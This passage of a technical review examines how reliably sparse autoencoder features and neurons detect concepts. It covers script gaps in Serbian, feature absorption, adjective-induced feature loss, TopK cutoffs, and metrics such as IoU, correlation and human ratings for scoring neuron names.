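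Tests on smaller models give the explanation some support. With the same labelling model throughout, the average Serbian miss rate in the deepest layer tested was 54% for Gemma 3 1B, 33% for the 12B model and 26% for the 27B model. Misses on English paraphrases stayed between 6% and 10%. This fits the idea that small models learn common forms well and larger models get better at the rare ones. However, the gap between Cyrillic and Latin miss rates hardly changed, at 9, 9 and 8 percentage points. The ratio between the two rates was larger in the bigger models mainly because their Latin miss rates were lower.

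Tokenization could also contribute. Serbian sentences average 45 tokens in Cyrillic and 39.5 when written in Latin script. Karne found that sentences with a larger difference in token count had only slightly lower overlap between scripts, with the difference explaining about 3% of the variation. But nearly every sentence takes more tokens in Cyrillic, and comparing sentences with one another can't detect an effect they all share. Karne also used overlap for this check instead of misses. Frequency and tokenization are hard to separate because tokenizers generally give common strings of characters fewer tokens.

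Another possibility is that later layers represent script because it is needed to choose the next token. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, studied Hindi and Arabic in their native scripts and in Latin letters. A simple classifier could barely distinguish native script from Latin using the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but did so almost perfectly using the later ones. This matches the depth at which Karne's script gap appears. A need to keep scripts apart doesn't by itself explain why Cyrillic should do worse, but Gurgurov and colleagues also found that a few late components control the switch to a native script, while Latin output depends on small contributions from many. They suggest that the model treats Latin as a privileged script.

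The most direct test of the frequency explanation would be to train two models on the same Serbian text, one mostly in Latin script and the other mostly in Cyrillic. If frequency is the cause, the second model's features should fail to activate on Latin text more often than the first model's.

### Which features fire instead?

Some studies of romanised text (text converted into Latin letters) seem to contradict the high overlap between the two Serbian scripts. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a program to romanise sentences in many languages with non-Latin scripts. The neurons and SAE features associated with a language's romanised form usually had an overlap below 0.3 with those for its native script, compared with Karne's 0.73 for the Serbian scripts. The romanised forms' overlap with English was close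 to zero.

The two studies counted different features. Verma and colleagues calculated how often each feature fired in every language and kept those that fired mainly in one. This would exclude a feature for diseases that fires equally in all languages, so the low overlap they found applies mostly to features that mark a language or its script. Karne counted every feature that fired on a sentence. Machine-romanised text is also rarer and less natural than text in either Serbian script, which is why Karne chose Serbian.

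Verma and colleagues also found that larger models could translate romanised text reasonably well while still using largely separate units for it. The active features can therefore change without the model losing the meaning. This may have happened in Karne's misses. When a feature for infectious diseases fails to fire on a Cyrillic sentence, a broader health feature might fire in its place, or a feature that detects diseases mainly in Serbian. Karne raises the first possibility but didn't examine which features fired instead.

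A broader feature would preserve only part of the meaning, perhaps because the model is less certain about rare text, while a Serbian feature could preserve all of it. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by listing the features that fire on the Serbian sentence but not on the English one, then testing each on other sentences about disease in both languages. In either case, someone who monitors only the original feature would miss the Cyrillic sentence.

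## How often does a feature miss inputs like those that activate it?

To measure specificity, researchers can start with the inputs on which a feature fired and check what they contain. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because they have to find inputs that should activate the feature without relying on its activations. Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens in a million and misses another 100 that express the same concept. Only about one in 10,000 of the tokens on which it doesn't fire is a miss, so a researcher could read thousands of them without finding any. Most concepts have no automatic check like the one for Arabic script that revealed the gap at "al-".

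### Word patterns and rated passages

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested SAE features with word patterns. For each feature, a program took up to 16 random passages that activated it and cut each one down to the shortest ending that still activated it. It then replaced the remaining tokens one at a time with a blank. If the feature still fired, the pattern allowed any token in that position. The program could then search other text for these short phrases with gaps.

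A feature's sensitivity to a pattern is the share of the pattern's matches on which the feature fires. One feature fired on 97% of the matches, although the pattern covered only 56% of a sample of the feature's activations. Another feature fired on 6% of the matches, and its pattern covered 5% of the sampled activations. A few words may not capture what activates a feature, so such low scores don't show that the feature is unreliable. Gao and colleagues chose the method because it needed little compute, and they acknowledge that it can describe only very simple patterns.

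A language model can search for less literal concepts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an informal experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 passages from 0 to 10 for their relevance to each of the concepts behind four features that Templeton and colleagues had examined closely: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. The 20 million tokens of text contained too few passages about the bridge to be useful. The other three features were inactive on most passages about their concepts, including highly relevant ones. For example, the tourist attractions feature did not activate anywhere in a description of Angkor Wat seen from the air.

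The researchers then checked every other feature in the SAE. One that responds to the history of tourist attractions fired on all the tourist passages rated 9 or 10. But the feature that fired on the most brain-science passages seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, whether or not the experiments concerned the brain. So high sensitivity alone doesn't make a feature a good detector of a concept.

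The misses could mean that "tourist attractions" is too broad a name for the feature, or that the feature fails to activate on passages just like those that activate it. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing the feature on new passages that resemble its examples, not just ones that fit its name.

### Writing new examples

A test by Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoids names altogether. It has four steps:

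1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 passages that activate the feature. Ten are the top-activating ones, and the other five come from a random draw that favors stronger activations. Each passage includes up to ten tokens on either side of the activating token.
2. Mark the activating tokens and show the passages to a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini. Ask it for new passages that keep what the examples share and vary in the same ways.
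3. Run ten of the new passages through the original model.
4. Record the share that activates the feature. This is its sensitivity score.

For a feature whose examples all mention watermelon, the new passages included a sorbet recipe and a watermelon-eating contest at a birthday party. Tian and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1-mini an automatic description of the feature, but this made the new passages less likely to activate it. They believe the descriptions were sometimes too general, a problem names also have.

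Their main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 features they tested scored well on sensitivity. They also gave each feature an interpretability score, based on how well a language model could use a description of the feature to predict which texts activate it. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on interpretability, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, meaning they missed at least half of the new passages. Twenty-three of those had a sensitivity of 0.2 or lower.

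Those misses would mean little if the new passages were poor imitations, so people compared individual passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. Of the 62 passages that had failed to activate the feature, they judged 79% indistinguishable from the examples and only one unrelated. Of the 24 passages that had activated it, they judged 83% indistinguishable. As a control, they also rated 16 passages written for other features, all of which they judged weakly related or unrelated.

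Tian and colleagues then found that average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the miss rate roughly doubled. Sensitivity also fell with size in all seven types of SAE they tested on a smaller scale. At a given size, SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once had higher average sensitivity.

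### How far to trust the scores

Ten passages per feature are enough to estimate average sensitivity across many features, but not to score one feature precisely. A feature that fires on five of the ten could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.81. The uncertainty may be even greater because the ten passages come from a single request and share short phrases more often than real examples do.

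Chance doesn't explain all the low scores, though. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.9 would score 0.5 or lower in only about one test in 600. If all 1,347 features had that sensitivity, two or three would score that low, compared with about 44 if their sensitivity were 0.8. In fact, 82 did. Some of the 82 therefore probably have a higher true sensitivity than their scores, but a feature that fires on 70% of similar passages would almost never score as low as 0.2.

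The human check is also small, with 62 passages in one group and 24 in the other, so the true difference could be as large as about 20 percentage points. People may overlook a detail that affects whether the feature activates, such as how a word divides into tokens. If the feature misses a passage that seems to match the examples, the cause could be an arbitrary gap in its response or a condition that no one noticed in the examples.

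Some passages gave the feature too little context. A language model processes text from left to right, so a feature can depend only on the current token and those before it. In about 30% of the new passages, five or fewer tokens came before the one meant to activate the feature, and these passages more often failed to activate it. Eight of the highly interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues suspect that a lack of context affected three of them.

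Tian and colleagues' results also describe only the 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features that passed two filters. A feature needed at least 15 activating passages in the 2 million tokens, and it had to fire on at least 90% of its own examples after they were shortened. The second filter prevents the test from counting a lack of context as poor sensitivity, but it favors features that depend on a few nearby words. Across 112 smaller SAEs, this filter raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98.

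The filters removed 51% of features from the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million. This difference could have distorted the comparison between sizes, but larger SAEs still had lower sensitivity when Tian and colleagues changed the 90% cutoff or adjusted for how often features fire.

The test provides little information about a feature's weaker responses. Ten of the 15 examples are top-activating and the other five are sampled in a way that favors strong activations, so the new passages resemble inputs near the top of the feature's activation range. A feature could score 1.0 and still fail to activate on most passages that resemble its weaker examples. The score also counts any activation above zero as a hit, even if it is a small fraction of the activations on the examples.

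This helps explain why Anthropic's features missed most relevant passages, while the average feature in Tian and colleagues' study fired on more than 80%. A description of Angkor Wat fits the broad category "tourist attractions" but may look nothing like the tourist feature's strongest examples. Tian and colleagues test only whether a feature fires on close imitations of its strongest examples.

### Feature absorption

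Some misses result from how SAEs learn. *A is for Absorption* explains how a specific feature can keep a general one from activating. For example, the "starts with S" feature described earlier misses "short", which has its own feature. The model's activation for "short" encodes both the word itself and its first letter, and an SAE can represent this information in two ways.

Suppose the direction **s** stands for "starts with S" and the direction **w** for the word "short". Both have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation for "short" is then

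x = **s** + **w**

With one feature for each direction, both fire at 1, for a total activation of 2. Alternatively, the "short" feature can point along **s** + **w** and fire alone at √2, or about 1.41. Both versions rebuild x perfectly, but the second uses only one feature and has a lower total activation. SAE training rewards sparsity, so it favors the second.

The general feature must then stay silent on "short", or the SAE would add **s** twice. It can do this by subtracting the specific direction from its input:

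z(x) = **s**·x − **w**·x

Here **s**·x measures how much of **s** the activation contains. For another word beginning with S, z is 1 − 0 = 1. For "short", z is 1 − 1 = 0, so the "short" feature has absorbed part of the general one.

The researchers reproduced this in a simulation with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one feature, present in 5% of inputs, appeared only alongside another that was present in 25%. The SAE's version of the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. It therefore missed a fifth of the inputs it should have fired on (5% out of 25%), for a sensitivity of 80%. Its specificity was perfect, so its top-activating inputs would all have fit its name.

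In Gemma 2 2B, the "short" feature aligns with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as closely as the main S feature does. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature does on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount of first-letter information. Setting the "short" feature to zero made the model much worse at identifying the first letter of "short", but had little effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature. The model still had the first-letter information, but someone monitoring the main S feature would have missed it.

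To measure how common this is, the researchers looked for words that a linear probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main features for the letter. They counted a word as absorbed if another feature pointed partly in the letter's direction and had a much larger effect on the model's spelling than any other feature did. The rate was higher in SAEs with more features and in those that allowed fewer to be active at once. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it excludes cases in which several features share the absorption or the main feature still activates weakly.

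Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity under the same two conditions. This is consistent with absorption, since a larger SAE has more specific features that can stop general ones from activating, but they did not check how many of the misses absorption caused. *A is for Absorption* found that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to prevent absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes a design meant to prevent it by learning general and specific features as a hierarchy.

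In the first-letter tests, SAEs with more active features tended to have higher sensitivity but lower specificity. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same trade-off in artificial data made from 16,384 known features. They knew which features were present in every input, so they could calculate sensitivity directly, and vague concepts or bad labels can't explain the misses. However, the SAEs had only 4,096 features, too few to give every true feature its own detector.

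### Adding an adjective

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features that represent "shovel" should keep firing when the adjective is added. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns. They started with a sentence such as "This is a shovel.", added up to five adjectives before the noun, and recorded which SAE features fired on the noun each time. The loss rate is the share of the original features that no longer fire:

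loss rate = number of original features that stop firing / number of original features

If 50 features fire on "shovel" and 30 of them still fire in "yellow shovel", the loss rate is 20/50, or 40%. The loss rate was typically between 20% and 60% across several models and types of SAE. It rose with the number of adjectives and was often higher in later layers. The first adjective usually caused the largest single loss.

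In artificial data, by contrast, SAEs with enough features mostly behaved as expected, and when two inputs were combined, nearly all the features that fired on either one alone still fired. So using an SAE doesn't necessarily cause the losses seen in real models.

Absorption could account for some of these misses, with a feature for yellow objects activating in place of a more general one. Bolik and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because they saw similar misses in Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct activations from small subsets of their features as well as from the full set. This training helps preserve general features and reduces absorption. But all the Gemma 3 SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs and none of the other models' SAEs were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the SAE type from that of the model.

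Interference is another possible cause. SAE directions aren't all at right angles, so adding one concept can change the pre-activation of another concept's feature. Adding random SAE directions to the activations for the plain nouns produced losses of similar size in some layers. In the Gemma models, however, these losses occurred mainly in the early and middle layers, while the losses from real adjectives tended to grow with depth.

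Some features should stop firing when an adjective is added, so the loss rate is not a miss rate for the concept "shovel". For example, a feature for a noun directly after "a" should not fire once "yellow" comes between them. Such features would also help explain why the first adjective has the largest effect. Bolik and colleagues found that the lost features were slightly less interpretable on average than those that remained, but they did not separate features that describe the object from features that depend on the word's position in the sentence.

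### Features near the cutoff

A feature can also stop firing because its score was barely high enough for it to be active. In a TopK SAE, only the k features with the highest scores can be active on a token. A small change in wording may push a feature near the cutoff out of the top k, even if its own score hardly changes.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often GPT-2 features that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase of it. They trained SAEs with every combination of three sizes and three values of k. The table shows the average sensitivity of "rare" features, which fire on between 0.5% and 5% of tokens.

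| What varied | Values | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Features allowed to be active (k) | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Total number of features | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Raising k lowered sensitivity, while SAE size made little difference. In the group of activations closest to the cutoff, 94.1% disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest above it. Paraphrases can also remove a word or phrase that a feature correctly responds to, but that alone wouldn't explain why a larger k makes misses more common.

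Tian and colleagues tested a different part of a feature's range and got results that seem to contradict these. They found that sensitivity fell in larger SAEs and rose when more features could be active (a larger k). They imitated a feature's strongest examples, which are usually far above any cutoff, while Huang and colleagues included every activation above zero. A larger k lets in more weak activations, which a change of wording can easily remove. It could therefore make a feature more reliable near its peak while adding unreliable responses at the bottom of its range.

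The SAEs also differ greatly in size. The largest that Huang and colleagues trained has about 12,000 features, fewer than a fifth as many as the smallest in the Gemma comparison, so their flat result across SAE sizes doesn't rule out a decline in much larger ones. Their "rare" features are also common compared with those in the million-feature SAE, where about 107 features fire on each token, so the average feature fires on about one token in 10,000.

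## How should a feature's range be scored?

Researchers often want one score for how well a name fits a feature, so they can compare thousands of names without reading examples for each. The score depends on both the formula and the mix of inputs in the test. When a concept is rare, the mix can affect the score more than the feature does.

### Rare concepts

Suppose a concept occurs in 0.13% of tokens, as Arabic script does in the data behind the Arabic feature. A feature fires on 90% of the tokens with the concept and on only 0.1% of the rest. In a million tokens, the counts would be:

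| | Tokens | Feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept present** | 1,300 | 1,170 |
| **Concept absent** | 998,700 | 999 |

The specificity is 1,170 out of 2,169, or 54%. Nearly half of the feature's firings are false alarms, even though it stays silent on 99.9% of the tokens without the concept. In general,

specificity = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the concept's share of all inputs (its base rate), s is the sensitivity and f is the share of inputs without the concept on which the feature fires.

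Many test sets contain equal numbers of inputs with and without the concept, which sets π to 50%. With 1,000 of each, this feature would fire on about 900 of the first group and one of the second. Its specificity would appear to be 99.9%.

Researchers can correct for this by weighting each input by the number of inputs it represents in the full dataset. Each token without the concept would then count as 999 tokens, so the result depends almost entirely on a few false alarms. The estimated specificity is 100% with no false alarms, 54% with one and 37% with two. Weighting removes the bias but leaves the estimate very uncertain, and the only way to fix this is to test many more inputs that lack the concept. About 100,000 of them would produce 100 false alarms, enough for a reasonable estimate.

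### Different scores for the same neuron

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compare scores using an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. The example below extends theirs to 1,000 images: five dogs, five cats, ten other animals and 980 objects. The neuron has an activation of 1 on every dog and cat and 0 on everything else, so "pet" is the right name, "dog" is too narrow and "animal" is too broad. Besides specificity and sensitivity, the table includes four other scores:

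- Accuracy is the share of images on which the name and the neuron agree.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is another name for the Jaccard index, here the overlap between the images that have the concept and those that activate the neuron.
- AUC, a ranking score, is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. Ties count as half.
- Correlation measures how closely the activation follows the presence of the concept in a straight line.

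| Score | "Dog" | "Pet" | "Animal" | What the score ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | Images with the concept on which the neuron is silent |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Firings on images without the concept |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 1 | 0.990 | How rare the concept is |
| IoU | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | Images with neither the concept nor a firing, and the size of activations |
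| AUC | 0.997 | 1 | 0.75 | How rare the concept is, and the size of activations |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 1 | 0.70 | The overall scale of the activations |

Specificity doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and sensitivity doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Accuracy barely changes because it depends mostly on the 980 objects. AUC has a similar problem with "dog", because the five cats that the name excludes are a tiny share of the images without a dog.

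Real neurons respond more strongly to some inputs than to others. If the activation is 10 on dogs and 2 on cats, the correlation for "dog" rises to 0.98 and the one for "pet" falls to 0.83, although the neuron still fires on every cat. AUC is 1 for both names. IoU is still higher for "pet" if any activation above zero counts as firing, but with a threshold of 5 it is higher for "dog". Correlation therefore suits someone who wants to explain most of the variation in a neuron's output, as does weighting by expected value. IoU with a threshold of zero is better for finding the limits of the neuron's range.

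### Does the score fall when the name is wrong?

A good score should fall when a neuron's name is too narrow or too broad, and Oikarinen and colleagues test for this with two sanity checks. They start with the best available name for a neuron and labels showing which inputs match that name. To imitate a name that is too narrow, they delete half of the positive labels at random. To imitate one that is too broad, they instead add positive labels to random inputs until the original number has doubled.

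They ran the checks on 18 scores, using real neurons from vision and language models as well as simulated ones that match a concept perfectly. A fall of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 was enough for a neuron to count, and a score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The table shows some of the results for real neurons, translated into the terms used here. (What Oikarinen and colleagues call recall is specificity, and what they call precision is sensitivity.)

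| Score | Falls when the name is too narrow | Falls when the name is too broad | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Sensitivity | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUC, ranking by activation | 52.8% | 99.99% | No |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Correlation, half the sample from top inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

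Only five scores passed: IoU, correlation, the F1 score, cosine similarity, and the area under a precision-recall curve. The F1 score always ranks names in the same order as IoU. Cosine similarity resembles correlation but is less dependable because it changes if every activation rises by the same amount.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For a simulated neuron that matches its concept perfectly, deleting half the concept's positive labels lowers accuracy by half the concept's base rate. Accuracy drops by 0.25 for a concept present in half of all inputs, but by 0.00005 for one present in 1 of every 10,000. IoU falls by 0.5 in both cases.

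A common way to score language-model descriptions is to test them on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, which is why the last row of the table matters. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. This test can detect that a description is too broad only if the random half includes an input that fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron. If such inputs make up 1% of the dataset, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. In the simulation, the score fell 22.6% of the time. This helps explain how GPT-4's descriptions of neurons could score highly and still have high error rates.

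A score that passes the checks can still mislead on a badly chosen test set. For the feature that fires on 90% of a rare concept, the correlation is 0.70 on natural text but 0.90 on the set with equal numbers of each kind. The checks also delete labels at random, which removes strong and weak responses in equal proportion, whereas a name like "dog" leaves out only the weak ones. The checks therefore don't show that correlation can favor such a name.

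As a second test, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known functions, mostly final-layer neurons trained to recognize a particular category. They measured how well each score ranked correct pairs of neuron and name above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation did best at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for IoU, 0.67 for specificity, and 0.66 for correlation on the mixture of top and random inputs. Neurons trained to match a named category may be unusually easy to score, so the checks on rare concepts are the stronger evidence.

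### Human ratings beyond the top examples

Most studies that ask people to judge a neuron's name show them only its top-activating inputs, so "animal" would get full marks for the pet neuron. Estimating correlation instead requires raters to say whether the concept is present in inputs from the whole dataset. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2026) estimates that labelling 50,000 images for one neuron and one name would cost about $600, or roughly $1 million for a few thousand neurons.

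They reduced the cost by choosing images that affect the correlation most. The ideal chance of selecting an image x is

q(x) ∝ |ā(x) × c̄(x)|

where ā(x) and c̄(x) measure how far the activation and the concept label are from their averages. Nobody knows the labels in advance, so the researchers estimated them with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They chose 80% of the sample this way and 20% uniformly at random, so that every image had some chance of selection. An image with ten times the usual chance then counts one-tenth as much in the result, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

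This cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. The method helps least with features that existing models such as SigLIP can't recognize. With 180 images per neuron, the average relative error fell from 0.68 to 0.09 for concepts that SigLIP recognized almost perfectly, but only from 0.271 to 0.268 for those it recognized little better than chance.

Rater errors are another problem, since the paid raters were wrong about 23% of the time. Suppose 5% of images contain the concept, three people rate each image, and their errors are independent. The majority would wrongly report the concept in 13% of the images without it, so about three-quarters of all positive majority votes would be false. The researchers instead used Bayes' rule to turn the ratings into a probability. With the same 5% starting estimate, three positive ratings give a 66% chance that the concept is present, and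 two out of three give only 15%. Starting from SigLIP's estimate for each image was even more accurate.

Together, the two techniques cut the cost of studying 1,000 neuron-name pairs from about $90,000 to $2,160. The researchers compared five naming methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The table shows the average correlations, first with the same 5% starting estimate for every image and then with SigLIP's estimates.

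| Naming method | ResNet-50, 5% start | ResNet-50, SigLIP start | Transformer, 5% start | Transformer, SigLIP start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. It was the only method designed to explain the whole range of activations, and the researchers think that is why it did best. DnD and MAIA use language models to describe mainly the top-activating images, and the names they produced were often too narrow.

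The size of the lead is less certain. Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its names, so starting from SigLIP's estimates could favor it. With the 5% start, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either model (p = 0.06 and 0.43), although its lead over the other three methods was significant.

Even the best average correlation, about 0.2, is low, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the names are wrong about the strongest inputs. If activations fall off exponentially, a name that fits exactly the top share p of inputs, and nothing else, has a correlation with the activation of

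ln(1/p) × √(p / (1 − p))

This comes to 0.46 for the top 1% and 0.22 for the top 0.1%. A name could therefore describe a neuron's top 0.1% of inputs perfectly and still explain only about 5% (0.22²) of the variation in its activation. Rating errors lower the measured correlations further.

In a validation test, *Beyond Top Activations* found that SigLIP's scores alone were about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron without SigLIP. The researchers recommend using only the automatic scores for budgets below about 100 ratings per neuron, and human ratings alone only above about 1,000.

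### Do the activations for different concepts separate?

Some researchers score a unit without giving it a name. They take inputs from several labelled classes and check whether the unit's activations differ between them. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used this approach to compare language-model neurons (again, coordinates of an internal vector) with SAE features. For k classes, their separability score is

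D = √( (H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k )

Here fᵢ is the distribution of the unit's activations on class i, M is an equal mixture of these distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the unit responds to every class the same way and 1 if no two classes' distributions overlap. The table shows the averages for Gemma 2 2B and two SAEs trained on it.

| Dataset | Neurons | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
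|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| AG News | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBPedia | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

SAE features scored higher on every dataset, and the larger SAE outscored the smaller one. But a high score doesn't mean that a unit responds to one concept. A neuron with a different activation level for each of DBPedia's 14 classes would score 1, although it responds to all of them. The formula would give a perfect detector for one class, inactive on the other 13, only 0.31, because its activation is the same for all 13.

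Fereidouni and colleagues avoid the second problem by giving a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one class. But this rule also gives the top score to a feature that fires on only a few texts in a class and misses thousands of others. It can raise the scores of SAE features but not those of neurons, which are active on every input. Some of the SAEs' advantage may therefore come from the rule, and leaving out the features it applies to would show how much.

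The equal mixture also hides base rates, as does a test set with equal numbers of each kind. And the score can only reflect labelled classes, so *Emotions* labels can't be used to test whether a feature separates legal from medical text. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs no concept labels.

Separability seems useful for predicting how selectively researchers can remove a concept from a model. Researchers weakened only some of each unit's activations and measured how much more accuracy the model lost on the target class than on the others. Across models and datasets, separability had a correlation of 0.77 with this difference. The correlation combines neurons and SAE features, so any other difference between the two could contribute to it.

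### Testing names on generated images

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, score a name by generating images of it, much as the sensitivity test for language features uses generated passages. Their method has three stages:

1. Select neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times their median, and collect each one's 20 top-activating images.
2. Crop the images to the region that activates the neuron most, group similar crops, and choose the two best-matching names for each group from a fixed list.
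3. Have an image generator draw each name. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more than 99% of the images in the dataset do.

One neuron in ResNet-18 received two names, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The first had an activation rate of 26% and the second had 98%, so the method kept only the second.

On ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' method had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best competing method. But they discard every name that scores below the initial average and then recalculate the average from the rest, which is bound to raise it. In the beard example, dropping the lower score would raise the average from 62% to 98% without improving either name. Without this stage, their average was 73%, which is fairer to compare with 58%. Even that comparison favors their method, because the first stage also removes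 neurons without a clear preference.

The activation rate measures sensitivity, with a high threshold for firing, so a name that is too narrow can score perfectly. If curly coats account for only a tenth of the images that activate the neuron, the rate could still be 98%. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining a test on generated images with human ratings of specificity, which would detect both names that are too broad and names that are too narrow. The ratings would need to include images that activate the neuron more weakly, since every name in this method comes from the neuron's top 20 images.

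### Can one number describe a range?

A single score can help choose between names for a neuron, but it can't show whether a name is too narrow or too broad. "Dog" and "animal" both have an IoU of 0.50 for the pet neuron, even though "dog" leaves out half of the images that activate it and "animal" includes ten that don't. Reporting specificity and sensitivity separately would show this difference. Reporting specificity at several activation levels, along with the concept's base rate, would also show whether a name fits only the strongest responses.

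The problem is worse for scores meant to show how polysemantic a whole SAE is. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove that limiting how much an SAE's features can mix concepts never makes the best achievable SAE more efficient or more accurate, and can make it worse. For example, when two concepts often occur together, an SAE that can activate only a few features at once can use one feature for both. A valid measure of polysemanticity should reflect this tradeoff. None of the widely used measures that Mencattini and colleagues tested on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2 clearly did, and a compute-intensive score based on language-model descriptions did worse than much simpler ones. However, the proof concerns the best possible SAEs, and trained ones may fall short for other reasons.

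*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that part of the difficulty is that researchers use "monosemanticity" for several properties. Some criteria give only inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, and others describe what makes a unit easier for people to understand. Only two define monosemanticity itself. The unit must correspond to a single variable that affects the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

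On this view, IoU, correlation and activation rate can provide evidence of monosemanticity but can't establish it, because they only compare activations with labels or names. A feature with a perfect score for "pet" might combine separate variables for dogs and cats. Short names are convenient for readers, but a feature that needs a long, awkward description might still represent one variable.
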